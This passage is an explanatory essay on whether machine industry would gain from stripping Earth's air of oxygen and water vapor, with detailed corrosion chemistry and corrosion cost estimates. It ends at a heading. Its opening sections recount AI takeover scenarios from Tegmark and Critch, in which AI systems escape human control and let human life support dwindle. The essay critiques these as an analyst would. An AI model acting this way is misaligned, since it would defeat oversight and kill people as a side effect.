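# Whether machine industry would gain from removing oxygen and water vapor from the environment

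## Where does the idea that machines would remove oxygen come from, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have imagined an economy of machines that changes Earth's air without regard for anything that breathes it. Tegmark (2023), in the TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, suggests what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might do: "Perhaps it removes the oxygen from the atmosphere to reduce metallic corrosion." The reasoning is that oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and machines contain a lot of metal but don't breathe. Whether the benefit would justify the resources required is mostly an engineering question, and the answer depends little on what one believes about AI.

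Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used the removal of oxygen to illustrate how humans could go extinct without malice, not as an engineering forecast. People drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, Tegmark writes; they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for the habitat and the horns. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would likewise have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, which could lead it to remove the oxygen. Tegmark qualifies the corrosion story with "perhaps" and gives no estimate of what anyone would save. He thinks it "much more likely" that people would die of some banal side effect, which they could foresee no better than the rhinos foresaw theirs.

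The more common worry, which is also more likely to come true, is that if powerful AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own purposes, people will tend to die as a side effect. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares described this in general terms on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

Two years before the TIME essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) included the loss of oxygen in a story of that kind. In the story, competing companies hand their management over to software, and those that hold back fall behind. The mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from the right materials, a site and electricity join them. This "production web" eventually needs no input from outside. Each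 company in it is, loosely, maximizing production. People enjoy very cheap goods for a while, then find that they can neither steer nor stop the companies. Things that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, gradually dwindle until nobody can survive.

Critch tells this story in three versions that all end the same way. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers lose theirs first in another, and in the last the banks automate and keep up with the companies instead of dropping out. Critch varies the details to illustrate the "robust agent-agnostic process" of the title, a course of events that competitive pressure sustains no matter who carries out the individual steps. Nobody in any version decides to get rid of oxygen, and none of the versions explains how it would be used up.

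*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a similar scenario in its catalog of ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, though oxygen plays no part in it. Robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels earn more than crops on the same land, and most of the remaining people starve. Along the way, pollution in some regions rises to levels toxic to humans, which is "of no consequence to machines". That claim is slightly overstated, because sulfur dioxide and hydrogen sulfide corrode metal as well as poison people.

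The catalog sorts catastrophes by whether anyone intended to kill. Tegmark's corrosion example and Critch's production web belong in the same category by that test, because in both people die without anyone intending it, but a test based on cost separates them.

### Tolerating, neglecting, removing

This literature conflates three claims: that machines can tolerate air without oxygen, that an economy of machines would neglect the oxygen supply and let it run down, and that such an economy would spend resources to remove the oxygen. Each claim needs different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because accepting that robots don't breathe makes all three seem plausible.

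For the idea to hold, machines must be able to work without oxygen, and most already can. Electric motors, solar panels and processors don't need oxygen to run, and rovers have worked for years on Mars, where the thin air is nearly all carbon dioxide. The exceptions are machines that burn fuel, such as gas turbines, diesel engines and blast furnaces. A machine industry, meaning an economy of factories, robots, power plants and computers that runs without people on site, would have to replace these machines or supply them with oxygen from tanks.

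For oxygen to be lost through neglect, something has to consume it faster than plants and algae replace it, and those in charge have to be indifferent to the loss. They don't have to benefit from it, just as a mill owner who lets a river go foul need not prefer foul rivers. Critch's ending requires no more motive than this, but the physical requirement is hard to meet. The atmosphere holds more than a million billion tonnes of oxygen, so the word "gradually" may cover a very long time.

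Removal is a purchase. Somebody has to spend energy and equipment on it that could have gone to other things, and indifference to life cannot supply the reason. Indifference strikes out one large objection to removing the oxygen, namely that everyone would die, and then leaves the question exactly where a bookkeeper would pick it up. An industry with no feelings about oxygen one way or the other will leave it alone unless taking it out pays. In Tegmark's sentence the payment is reduced corrosion, so the saving on corrosion has to carry the whole case. (An AI that wanted people dead might take away their oxygen as a weapon. Rust would then explain nothing.)

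The two stories are also hard to combine. If one company in the production web paid to clear the atmosphere of oxygen, it would bear the entire bill, while its rivals' machines would stop rusting for free. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and competing firms are bad at paying for them. The same competitive pressure that drives Critch's story would eliminate a company that tried it. Deliberate removal therefore fits best with a single owner of most of the world's machinery, or with firms that can agree to split the cost. The second possibility deserves some weight because Critch's automated companies negotiate unusually quickly and inventively.

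### Air, moisture and what could replace them

Dry air is about 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and 0.9 percent argon by volume, with about 0.04 percent carbon dioxide and traces of other gases. Nitrogen and argon do not react with ordinary metals at ordinary temperatures. Water vapor adds anywhere from almost nothing over the Antarctic interior to about 4 percent in the wettest tropical air. The argument that air is bad for machines therefore applies only to the oxygen, which is about a fifth of the air, and the water vapor, which is a percent or so.

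The moisture matters because of atmospheric corrosion, which is the attack on metal by air and the thin film of water that air leaves on it. How much water settles on a surface depends more on how close the air is to holding all the vapor it can than on how much vapor it contains. Relative humidity measures this as the vapor in the air as a percentage of the most the air can hold at that temperature. That maximum rises steeply as air warms. At 20 °C a cubic meter of air can hold about 17 grams of vapor, so air with half that amount has a relative humidity of 50 percent. If no vapor is added or removed, warming this air to 30 °C lowers its relative humidity to about 28 percent, while cooling it to 10 °C raises it to 95 percent.

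If the air cools a little more, the vapor begins to condense. This happens at the dew point, which is slightly above 9 °C for the air in this example. A steel beam that cools to 8 °C on a clear night will be wet in the morning, even though the previous afternoon was dry. By contrast, waste heat keeps a running computer dry. If its surfaces are at 40 °C, the air touching them has a relative humidity of only about 16 percent.

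Engineers who need very dry air usually specify it by dew point, because the dew point does not change when the room warms up. A lower dew point means drier air. At normal pressure, a dew point of −40 °C means roughly 130 molecules of water per million molecules of gas, compared with about 11,500 for the room air in the example.

Drying removes water vapor but leaves the oxygen. To remove both, an operator can use a sealed enclosure, which is any closed volume, from a disk drive to a building, whose gas differs from the air outside. The operator fills it with an inert atmosphere, a gas that doesn't react with the things it surrounds. Nitrogen is the usual choice because it is cheap and already makes up most of the air. Whether a gas is inert depends on the material, so operators use argon for materials that react with nitrogen, such as lithium metal or hot titanium.

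Vacuum goes further and removes nearly all the gas. In high vacuum, the pressure is below about a millionth of an atmosphere, which leaves too little air to cause much corrosion or carry off much heat.

Removing the oxygen and water vapor from Earth's atmosphere would leave nearly pure nitrogen at a little over three-quarters of today's sea-level pressure. This would be an inert atmosphere rather than a vacuum, so fans would still cool machines. Experience with machines in nitrogen-filled rooms and boxes is therefore directly relevant to the proposal. Satellites are a less reliable guide because they operate without the nitrogen as well.

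### What the removal claim needs

The first condition is that oxygen and water vapor impose real costs on machine industry. They surely do, through repairs, early replacement, paint, expensive alloys and stoppages. Published estimates put the cost of all corrosion at a few percent of world output. But much of that damage happens in soil, in seawater and inside pipes full of chemicals, and only the damage that removing the two gases from the air would prevent counts as a saving.

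Machine industry must also lose less by doing without oxygen and water vapor than it saves by removing them. It would lose combustion, as well as some of the protection against corrosion known as passivation. Aluminum and stainless steel resist corrosion because a thin oxide film forms on their surfaces, and the film needs oxygen or water to grow back after a scratch.

Removing oxygen and water vapor everywhere must also be better than every local remedy, because anyone deciding how to spend has to compare it with the next best option. Casual versions of the idea leave out this premise, which looks like the hardest to meet. Besides leaving a machine to rust, the options include painting it, heating it, putting a roof over it, sealing it in nitrogen, or building it in a desert or in orbit.

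A little notation makes the comparison exact. For each machine *i*, let $d_i$ be the damage that oxygen and water vapor do to it in a year if nobody protects it. Let $p_i$ be the yearly cost of the best local remedy, including any damage that gets past it. A sensible operator pays whichever of the two is smaller. Let *G* be the yearly cost of changing the whole atmosphere and keeping it changed, with the initial outlay spread over the years of use, and let *L* be the yearly value of what industry loses with the gases. If the change ended all of this damage, which is the most favorable assumption, it would pay only when

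$$G + L < \sum_i \min(d_i, p_i)$$

The right-hand side is the most that removal could save, and it can be far below the total damage that the gases would do to bare metal. Suppose a motor would lose $100 a year to rust in the open, but a coating that costs $5 a year prevents it (the figures are invented). Removing oxygen from the planet's air would then save the owner only the $5 spent on the coating. Multiplying the $100 by the number of motors in the world therefore gives a figure that is irrelevant to the decision. Every improvement in coatings or seals further weakens the case for removal, even if the air stays just as corrosive.

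By the same inequality, removal might make sense for a large enough industry. The right-hand side grows with the amount of machinery, while *G* hardly changes, because the atmosphere is the same size however many factories there are. *L* may grow too, since a larger industry may also lose more. If *L* grows more slowly than the savings, there is a break-even scale, the amount of exposed machinery at which changing the whole atmosphere would cost the same as protecting each machine separately. An argument for removal has to show that an industry that could fit on Earth could reach that scale. It also has to explain why the industry would leave so much of its equipment in the open air as it grew.

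## How do oxygen and water vapor damage machines?

A rusting steel beam is a short-circuited electric cell, and the cell needs oxygen and water at the same time. At one spot on the damp surface, the anode, iron atoms dissolve as charged ions and leave their electrons behind in the metal:

$$\mathrm{Fe \rightarrow Fe^{2+} + 2e^-}$$

The electrons travel through the steel to another spot, the cathode, where oxygen dissolved in the water takes them up:

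$$\mathrm{O_2 + 2H_2O + 4e^- \rightarrow 4OH^-}$$

Curtin University's *Atmospheric Corrosion* lists this as the primary cathode reaction in most cases of atmospheric corrosion. A film of water covers both spots and completes the circuit, because ions can drift through it. Electrons cannot pile up in the steel, so the iron dissolves only as fast as something at the cathode uses them. The iron ions then combine with the hydroxide from the cathode, and more oxygen turns the product into brown rust. The whole sequence adds up to

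$$\mathrm{4Fe + 3O_2 + 2H_2O \rightarrow 4FeO(OH)}$$

Without oxygen, the electrons have almost nowhere to go. Without water, the circuit is open, no matter how much oxygen there is.

Since each iron atom gives up two electrons, the current in the cell translates directly into lost metal. The depth of metal lost per unit of time is

$$r = \frac{iM}{nF\rho}$$

where *i* is the current per unit of area, *M* the molar mass of iron (55.85 grams), *n* the two electrons, *F* Faraday's constant (96,485 coulombs per mole of electrons) and *ρ* the density of iron (7.87 grams per cubic centimeter). A current of 1 microampere per square centimeter removes about 11.6 micrometers (µm) of iron in a year, roughly a sixth of the width of a human hair.

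The water film is often too thin to see. *Atmospheric corrosion* (Lyon, 2020), a guide for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, gives its thickness as less than 1 µm on clean metal in air below 100 percent relative humidity, 10 to 500 µm under dew, and more in rain. Oxygen crosses such films easily. By a rough calculation from textbook diffusion rates, a film 100 µm thick lets through enough oxygen to dissolve over 2,000 µm of steel a year, while steel in a typical town loses 25 to 50 µm. Even if the steel is wet for only a third of the year, the film could supply more than ten times the oxygen that the rusting uses. Lyon concludes that the rate is controlled instead by whether the surface is wet enough and how easily oxygen and water get through existing rust.

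Steel corrodes fastest while it is getting wet and while it is drying out, because the film of water on its surface is then thin and full of dissolved salts. According to Lyon, those two phases account for 60 to 80 percent of the damage in a typical wet-dry cycle. The rust layer slows corrosion over the years but does not stop it, because the layer is porous. Total metal loss grows roughly as time to the power 0.7, so steel loses about eight times as much metal in twenty years as in the first year.

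### How damp the air has to be

*Back to Basics* (2024), from the corrosion engineering trade magazine *Materials Performance*, explains that a thin oxide film can keep clean iron from rusting even at 99 percent relative humidity, until a contaminant such as acid rain destroys the film. Real machines carry dust, salt, fingerprints and old rust. On these surfaces, corrosion speeds up sharply above a critical relative humidity, which engineers usually put at 50 to 70 percent for common metals.

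Fine cracks and pores hold liquid water in air well short of saturation, so a rusty surface gets wet sooner than a polished one. Salt has a larger effect because a dry salt crystal takes up water from the air and dissolves once the humidity passes a threshold. Lyon gives this threshold as 81 percent for ammonium sulfate, 78 percent for sodium chloride and 35 percent for magnesium chloride. Sea salt contains some magnesium chloride, so a steel part with sea salt on it is wet even at 40 percent humidity. Chloride also makes the water film more conductive and helps break down protective oxide films.

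Sulfur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, dissolves in the film and makes it acidic, as Babutzka (2022) explains. The resulting sulfuric acid turns iron into iron sulfate, and oxygen then converts the sulfate to rust and releases the acid again:

$$\mathrm{4FeSO_4 + O_2 + 6H_2O \rightarrow 4FeO(OH) + 4H_2SO_4}$$

A little acid can therefore dissolve a lot of iron. *Annual Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel Worldwide* (Chico, De la Fuente, Díaz and colleagues, 2017) shows this effect in records from three international test programs. Steel in Prague lost 55.6 µm in a year when 62 milligrams of sulfur dioxide settled on each square meter per day, and 8.4 µm in a later year when 3.7 milligrams did. Cleaner fuel had eliminated about 85 percent of the corrosion, while average humidity fell only from 79 to 73 percent and the oxygen did not change.

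### Rates from Antarctica to Panama

Engineers rank outdoor and indoor air by how much metal a standard sample loses in its first year. They usually use the scale in ISO 9223, *Corrosion of metals and alloys* (2012).

| Class | Corrosivity | Carbon steel lost in first year (µm) | Typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Very low | up to 1.3 | Heated offices and museums; some deserts, central Antarctica |
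| C2 | Low | 1.3–25 | Unheated storage; clean countryside, small towns |
| C3 | Medium | 25–50 | Laundries, breweries; ordinary cities, mild coasts |
| C4 | High | 50–80 | Swimming pools; polluted cities, coasts without spray |
| C5 | Very high | 80–200 | Mines; heavily polluted or salty areas |
| CX | Extreme | 200–700 | Unventilated sheds in the humid tropics; offshore and the worst industrial sites |

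Where nobody has exposed a sample, the standard offers a formula that its authors fitted to 128 measurements. For carbon steel it is

$$r = 1.77\,P^{0.52}e^{0.020H+f(T)} + 0.102\,S^{0.62}e^{0.033H+0.040T}$$

Here *r* is the first-year loss in µm, *P* and *S* are the rates at which sulfur dioxide and chloride settle on the surface (in milligrams per square meter per day), *H* is the average relative humidity in percent, and *T* is the average temperature in °C. *f(T)* equals 0.150(*T* − 10) up to 10 °C and −0.054(*T* − 10) above it, presumably because warm surfaces dry sooner. Lowering the average humidity from 80 to 40 percent reduces the sulfur term by 55 percent and the chloride term by 73 percent. For steel, the estimates have an error of about −33 to +50 percent.

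The formula has no term for oxygen because oxygen makes up the same share of the air, about a fifth, at nearly every test site, which left no variation to fit. Outdoor tests are therefore good evidence of how much damage drier or cleaner air would prevent, but they do not directly show the effect of removing oxygen.

The lowest corrosion rates come from the polar interiors. Colin Pearson's project for the Australian Antarctic Division, *Corrosivity Mapping of Antarctica utilising exposure of standard alloy coupons*, found that steel corroded more than 500 times faster on the Antarctic coast than far inland. The slowest rate anyone had measured was at Vostok, 1,200 kilometers from the sea. *Corrosion behaviour of welded low-carbon steel in the Arctic marine environment* (Choi and Kim, 2018) cites earlier measurements in which steel lost 0.10 to 0.87 µm a year in the Antarctic and 1.14 to 3.08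 µm in the Arctic, but up to 222 µm at stations close to the sea.

Cold alone does not explain the low figures. Srinivasan, who runs test racks in Alaska, says the corrosion reactions continue down to between −20 and −25 °C. Steel on the salty coast of Kodiak Island corroded at least four times as fast as steel at three other Alaskan sites. But in deep cold, even humid air does little harm. *Prediction of First-Year Corrosion Losses of Carbon Steel and Zinc* (Panchenko and Marshakov, 2017) lists a loss of about 1 µm at Oimyakon in Siberia, where the humidity averages 71 percent and the temperature −17 °C. Machines with more delicate parts can also last in such places. Materials Performance's *Antarctica* (2020) describes a radio set, left by its crew in a hut on the Antarctic Peninsula in the late 1950s, that looked only modestly corroded about sixty years later.

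The evidence from hot deserts is less clear. Steel at San Juan, a dry site in Argentina, lost 4.6 and 4.9 µm in the two tests that Chico and colleagues list. Panchenko and Marshakov consider the San Juan data uncertain, and they also distrust the results from a Peruvian site with 33 to 37 percent average humidity, where steel apparently lost 15 µm or more. Steel also lost 4.9 µm at Porto Velho in the Brazilian Amazon, which had 90 percent humidity and 2 meters of rain a year but hardly any salt or sulfur dioxide in the air. In Toledo, Spain, which is neither a desert nor especially cold, steel lost just 0.5 µm in a year when the air was clean.

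Near the sea, moving a short distance inland can change the corrosion rate more than moving to a different climate. In *Long-Term Corrosivity at NASA Kennedy Space Center as a Function of Distance*, Montgomery, Pierre and McMullen measured corrosion of 295 µm a year on a Florida beach 45 meters from the Atlantic, and 23 µm a year at a site 183 meters from the water. Chloride deposits fell from 982 to 71 milligrams per square meter per day over that distance, partly because vegetation shielded the second site. NASA's *Corrosion at KSC* describes the beach as more corrosive than any other known test site in the United States. The corrosion rate was higher at Fort Sherman, on the coast of Panama, at 373 µm a year.

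Damage varies more than 3,000-fold from Antarctica to Panama, although the air is 21 percent oxygen everywhere. A machine owner can get most of that reduction in damage by choosing where to put the machines.

Average thickness loss does not reveal stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and corrosion together split a metal that has lost almost no weight. Curtin University illustrates this with the 1985 collapse of a swimming pool roof in Uster, Switzerland, which killed twelve people. The roof fell because chloride in the air had cracked the stainless steel rods that held it up.

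### Circuit boards, hot metal and plastics

Electronics can fail from amounts of corrosion too small to see on a steel beam. Two neighboring conductors on a circuit board may be a fraction of a millimeter apart with several volts between them. If moisture and a trace of salt or soldering residue bridge the gap, metal dissolves from the positive conductor, crosses the film as ions and plates out on the negative one. The deposit grows back across the gap as a branching metal filament and eventually causes a short circuit. This process, called electrochemical migration, can occur with copper, silver and tin. The board's voltage drives the reaction, so it needs water but no oxygen.

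Sulfur gases turn exposed copper into copper sulfide, which creeps over the insulating surface of the circuit board until it shorts separate conductors together. They also corrode through the silver inside the end caps of some resistors, which breaks the circuit. According to ISO, hydrogen sulfide normally reaches 1 to 5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, but 20 to 250 near some industries and animal sheds. Moisture greatly speeds up the corrosion of copper, but silver tarnishes even in fairly dry air. Hydrogen sulfide generally needs oxygen or another oxidant to corrode either metal at an appreciable rate, whereas sulfur vapor can react with both directly.

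Hot metal needs no water to corrode. At room temperature, dry oxygen covers iron with an oxide film a few millionths of a millimeter thick, and growth then practically stops because ions can barely move through the solid. Heat lets them move. While the oxide layer stays intact, its thickness *x* follows

$$x^2 = k_p t$$

so a layer ten times as thick takes a hundred times as long to grow. The constant $k_p$ rises steeply with temperature, and ordinary steel scales badly above roughly 550 to 600 °C. Repeated heating and cooling makes things worse, because the oxide flakes off and exposes fresh metal. Some hot materials would not last at all without protection: a glowing tungsten filament burns out within seconds in open air, and the graphite electrodes of electric steel furnaces slowly burn away in use.

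Water vapor can also oxidize hot iron, through a reaction that chemical plants once used to make hydrogen:

$$\mathrm{3Fe + 4H_2O \rightarrow Fe_3O_4 + 4H_2}$$

Plastics and rubber age mainly through oxidation and hydrolysis. Oxidation starts when heat or ultraviolet light breaks a bond in the material's long molecules and leaves a reactive fragment. Oxygen attaches to the fragment, which then pulls a hydrogen atom off a neighboring molecule and creates another fragment, so a single break can lead to many. This chain reaction makes cable insulation and seals brittle, and a similar one thickens lubricating oil. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, also cracks stretched rubber. In hydrolysis, water splits the links in polyesters, nylons and some polyurethanes. This reaction is slow at room temperature but much faster in hot, damp equipment.

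### Removing one gas or both

These kinds of damage respond differently to the loss of each gas.

| Damage | Dry air with oxygen | Humid air without oxygen | Neither gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust on cool steel | Nearly stops | Falls to slow attack by acids and water | Stops |
| Metal migration on circuit boards | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Sulfide on copper and silver | Slows; silver still tarnishes | Slows, except with sulfur vapor | Slows, except with sulfur vapor |
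| Oxidation of hot metal | Continues | Slows | Nearly stops |
| Oxidation of plastics and oils | Continues | Nearly stops | Nearly stops |
| Hydrolysis of plastics | Stops | Continues | Stops |

Dry air does little damage to cool steel, even with its normal oxygen content. Heated offices, schools and museums fall into class C1, so bare steel in them loses at most 1.3 µm in the first year. At that rate, a plate 5 millimeters thick would lose about 3 percent of its thickness in a century.

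The air does not have to be very dry to limit corrosion. Below about 35 percent relative humidity, even the magnesium chloride in sea salt stays solid. If the outside air is at 20 °C and 80 percent humidity, keeping the metal 15 degrees warmer lowers the humidity at its surface below that level. Many running machines produce enough waste heat to do this.

In wet surroundings without oxygen, steel corrodes much more slowly, but it does corrode. The electrons from the iron can go to hydrogen ions instead:

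$$\mathrm{2H^+ + 2e^- \rightarrow H_2}$$

How much this matters depends on how acidic the water is. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.5 because carbon dioxide dissolves in it. At that pH, the dissolved oxygen can accept over 300 times as many electrons as the free hydrogen ions can, so removing the oxygen prevents nearly all of the corrosion. Lyon mentions rain as acidic as pH 2.8, in which the hydrogen ions can accept more electrons than the oxygen. A surface under such rain would keep dissolving even without oxygen, although the sulfuric acid would no longer regenerate, since that step needs oxygen. Some of the hydrogen produced can also enter high-strength steel and make it brittle.

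Old rust would prolong the damage for a while. Lyon notes that brown rust can turn back into iron hydroxide, taking up electrons as oxygen does. An already rusty beam would therefore keep losing iron in damp nitrogen until the reactive part of the rust ran out. In pipes, tanks and mud, sulfate-reducing bacteria add to the damage. They live without oxygen and produce hydrogen sulfide, which attacks steel. They need liquid water and nutrients, so they are a much smaller concern on a beam in the open air.

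The two gases also differ in how much of each must be removed. Halving the humidity can dry a wet surface and nearly stop the corrosion. If the oxygen were halved instead, this would probably prevent at most half of the corrosion, and perhaps much less, because the water film can carry far more oxygen than rusting uses. Oxygen must fall to a small fraction of its normal level before cool, wet steel is safe.

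For cool machinery, drying the air is usually better than removing oxygen. It stops rust, migration and hydrolysis together, and partial drying is often enough. Tegmark imagines a superintelligence that removes oxygen to reduce corrosion, but if it could remove only one gas, removing water vapor would better protect most steel structures and electronics.

Removing oxygen would most help hot metal, and plastics and oils that have to last in warm conditions. Drying the air would do almost nothing for a furnace part at 800 °C. Removing both gases would help it a great deal, though the remaining carbon dioxide would still slowly oxidize hot iron. But very hot parts mostly work inside furnaces, turbines and reactors, where the gas around them is already separate from the outside air or easily could be.

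## What does corrosion cost, and how much of that would end without oxygen and water vapor?

The usual estimate of what corrosion costs the world is $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of world output in 2013. Koch, Varney and colleagues (2016) calculated it for NACE International, a professional society, in *International Measures of Prevention, Application, and Economics of Corrosion Technologies Study*, known as the IMPACT study. The figure covers all corrosion, not only corrosion in air. Koch and colleagues also estimate that owners could avoid 15 to 35 percent of the cost, or $375 to $875 billion, with existing methods.

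### How five national studies became a world total

Koch and colleagues relied only on existing data. They used national studies from five countries to work out what corrosion cost as a percentage of output in agriculture, industry and services. Then they applied those percentages to the 2013 output of nine regions.

| Region | Source of the percentages | Cost ($ billion) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
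| Europe | United Kingdom, 1970 | 702 | 3.8% |
| United States | United States, 1998 | 451 | 2.7% |
| China | India, 2011–12 | 395 | 4.2% |
| Arab world | Kuwait, 1987 | 140 | 5.0% |
| Russia | India, 2011–12 | 85 | 4.0% |
| India | India, 2011–12 | 70 | 4.2% |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Macau | Average of India and Japan | 59 | 2.5% |
| Japan | Japan, 1997 | 52 | 1.0% |
| Rest of the world | Average of all five | 553 | 3.4% |

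The largest entry, Europe, makes up 28 percent of the world total and depends on a British survey that was 43 years old in 2013. The percentage for US industry may also be too high. The IMPACT study divided the corrosion cost by an output of $1,712 billion, which gives 9.3 percent, but the branches of US industry in its table add up to $2,778 billion, which would give 5.7 percent. Unless the branch figures measure something other than output, this alone makes the world total about $116 billion too high.

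The five studies did not all count the same things. Herbert Uhlig, who made the earliest national estimate in 1949, mainly added up what Americans spent on paint, resistant alloys, inhibitors (chemicals that slow corrosion) and other protection against corrosion. His total left out most of the work that owners did themselves and the value they lost when equipment wore out early. In Britain, T. P. Hoar's committee asked experts in each industry what corrosion cost that industry, including the damage.

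The third approach, input-output analysis, starts from a table of what every industry buys from every other. Economists at the research institute Battelle used it to compare the American economy of 1975 with an imaginary one in which metal never corrodes. Pipeline companies in that economy buy no protective coatings, so coating makers buy fewer chemicals, and so on through 130 industries. This comparison is the closest anyone has come to estimating the cost savings in the world that Tegmark's superintelligence would be trying to create, although it eliminates corrosion in soil and chemical plants as well as in air.

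Estimates of corrosion's cost depend heavily on the method used. Japanese researchers estimated their country's costs for 1997 with all three methods and got 0.77 percent of national output with Uhlig's, 1.02 percent with Hoar's and 1.88 percent with input-output analysis. Koch and colleagues used the Hoar figure for Japan because it came with a breakdown by sector. Their Indian and Kuwaiti figures come from input-output models, which probably helps explain why corrosion appears to cost Kuwait's service sector 8.3 percent of its output and Japan's only 0.1 percent.

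### Newer figures that are not new estimates

No new worldwide estimate seems to have replaced the IMPACT study. *Annual Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel Worldwide* cites a separate figure from the World Corrosion Organization, €1.3 to 1.4 trillion or 3.8 percent of world output, but most later figures are copied from earlier ones. AMPP's *From Rust to Risk* (2025), a campaign announcement, repeats the $2.5 trillion as a current annual cost. *The Cost of Corrosion*, by the powder-coating brand Interpon, raises the total to more than $3 trillion and says that up to 35 percent of it, or as much as $875 billion, is preventable, but $875 billion is 35 percent of the old $2.5 trillion. *Synthesis of MnFe2O4 Spinel on Rusted Q235 Steel Surface*, a laboratory paper on protective coatings, gives the cost as $250 billion but still equates it with 3.4 percent of world output, so its dollar figure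 is missing a zero.

These repetitions add no evidence for the original number. The percentage is at least less dated than the dollar amount, because the world economy has grown since 2013. World output was $96.1 trillion in 2021, and 3.4 percent of that is about $3.3 trillion.

### Where the money goes

The most detailed breakdown comes from one of the five national studies, the Federal Highway Administration's *Corrosion Cost and Preventive Strategies in the United States* (2002), which Koch also led. It estimates the direct cost, borne by those who own or operate the metal, at $276 billion a year, or 3.1 percent of US output in 1998. About half of that comes from sectors the researchers examined individually. The table lists the largest of these sectors and roughly classifies where the metal corrodes.

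| Sector | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Main surroundings of the metal |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water and sewers | 36.0 | Water and soil |
| Motor vehicles | 23.4 | Air and road salt |
| Defense | 20.0 | Air and seawater |
| Highway bridges | 8.3 | Air and road salt |
| Oil and gas transmission pipelines | 7.0 | Soil and the fluids inside |
| Tanks for hazardous materials | 7.0 | Air (4.5) and soil (2.5) |
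| Electric utilities | 6.9 | Mostly water and steam |
| Pulp and paper | 6.0 | Process chemicals |
| Gas distribution | 5.0 | Soil |
| Petroleum refining | 3.7 | Process fluids |
| Ships | 2.7 | Seawater |
| Eleven smaller sectors | 11.9 | Mixed |

Much of this money pays for prevention and upkeep. Operation and maintenance make up 52 percent of pipeline companies' corrosion costs, capital makes up 38 percent, and failures only 10 percent. Airlines and other aircraft owners spend $1.7 billion of their $2.2 billion in corrosion costs on maintenance. Replacing the worst bridges costs $3.8 billion a year. Maintaining concrete bridge decks and supports, whose steel reinforcement rusts, costs another $4 billion, and painting steel bridges costs $0.5 billion.

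The researchers' second estimate, by Uhlig's method, was $121 billion. Paint and similar coatings account for $107 billion of it, compared with $7.7 billion for stainless steel and other resistant alloys, $1.4 billion for metal coatings such as zinc, and $1.1 billion for inhibitors. But the paint itself costs only $6.7 billion. The rest is the cost of applying it, which the researchers inferred from studies in which the material made up 4 to 20 percent of a job's cost. Coatings would cost $40 billion in total at 20 percent and $174 billion at 4 percent.

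The other half of the $276 billion is extrapolated. The largest part is $50 billion for construction, an industry the researchers did not examine. They assumed that it loses the same share of its output to corrosion as transportation and utilities, 13.2 percent. They assigned no corrosion cost to shops, banks or hospitals.

### The share that comes from the air

Removing oxygen and water vapor from the air would directly end only atmospheric corrosion. *Annual Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel Worldwide* attributes more than half of all corrosion damage to the atmosphere, on the grounds that most metal equipment operates in air.

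Atmospheric corrosion costs about $62 billion, or 45 percent of the $138 billion in the sectors that the researchers examined, if we count power lines, a few small items, and all corrosion in vehicles, defense, bridges, aircraft, railroad cars, farm machinery and aboveground tanks. This count is generous, since warships sit in seawater and tanks also corrode from the inside. Buried pipes, seawater and process fluids account for most of the rest of the $138 billion.

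The extrapolated half probably has a higher share of atmospheric corrosion, because it includes so much construction. If all of it were atmospheric, atmospheric corrosion would make up 72 percent of the total. So "more than half" is plausible, but a share much above 70 percent is hard to reconcile with what Americans spend on water mains.

Removing oxygen from the air would also eventually slow some of the rusting of buried pipes and ships, because the oxygen in soil and surface water comes from the air. Acids, hot process fluids and bacteria that live without oxygen would still corrode metal.

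### An upper bound on the saving

The most that removing both gases could save in a year is

$$S = Y \times c \times a \times (1-m)$$

where *Y* is yearly output, *c* the share of output that corrosion costs, *a* the atmospheric share of that cost, and *m* the part that owners could avoid anyway with existing methods. The last term leaves out savings that better painting would bring anyway. Carmakers show how large such savings can be. According to Koch and colleagues, the cost of building rust protection into American vehicles and repairing rust in them fell from $18.6 billion in 1975 to $9.0 billion in 1999, in constant dollars and leaving out depreciation. Output rose from 9 to 13 million vehicles over the same period, and the average vehicle on the road became 49 percent older. Koch and colleagues warn that the two years' figures come from different methods.

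To make the bound as favorable to removal as the evidence allows, assume that:

1. Corrosion really does cost 3.4 percent of output.
2. The atmosphere causes 72 percent of it.
3. All atmospheric corrosion stops at once, and nobody needs paint, zinc or stainless steel to prevent it.
4. Existing methods could avoid only 15 percent of the cost, the bottom of the range in the IMPACT study.
5. Removing the gases costs nothing, and industry loses nothing by doing without them.

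The saving is then 0.034 × 0.72 × 0.85, or about 2.1 percent of output. At 2021 levels, that is $2.0 trillion a year.

Indirect costs, which fall on people other than the owner, such as drivers stuck in traffic while a crew repairs a bridge, could raise the figure. The Federal Highway Administration study puts them as high as the direct costs for the economy as a whole, though this is more an assumption than a measurement. For bridges alone, it calculates that delays cost road users more than ten times what corrosion costs the owners.

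| Assumptions | Share of output | At 2021 output |
|---|---|---|
| Half atmospheric, 35% avoidable, direct costs only | 1.1% | $1.1 trillion |
| 72% atmospheric, 15% avoidable, direct costs only | 2.1% | $2.0 trillion |
| The same, with equal indirect costs | 4.2% | $4.0 trillion |
| All corrosion ends everywhere, 15% avoidable, with equal indirect costs | 5.8% | $5.6 trillion |

Ending corrosion in air would save at most about 4 percent of output, and a saving nearer 1 percent seems more likely. Most of the saving would come from removing the water vapor, since cool steel hardly rusts in dry air. These figures exclude the aging of plastics and oils because the studies count only metal.

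### What would change without people

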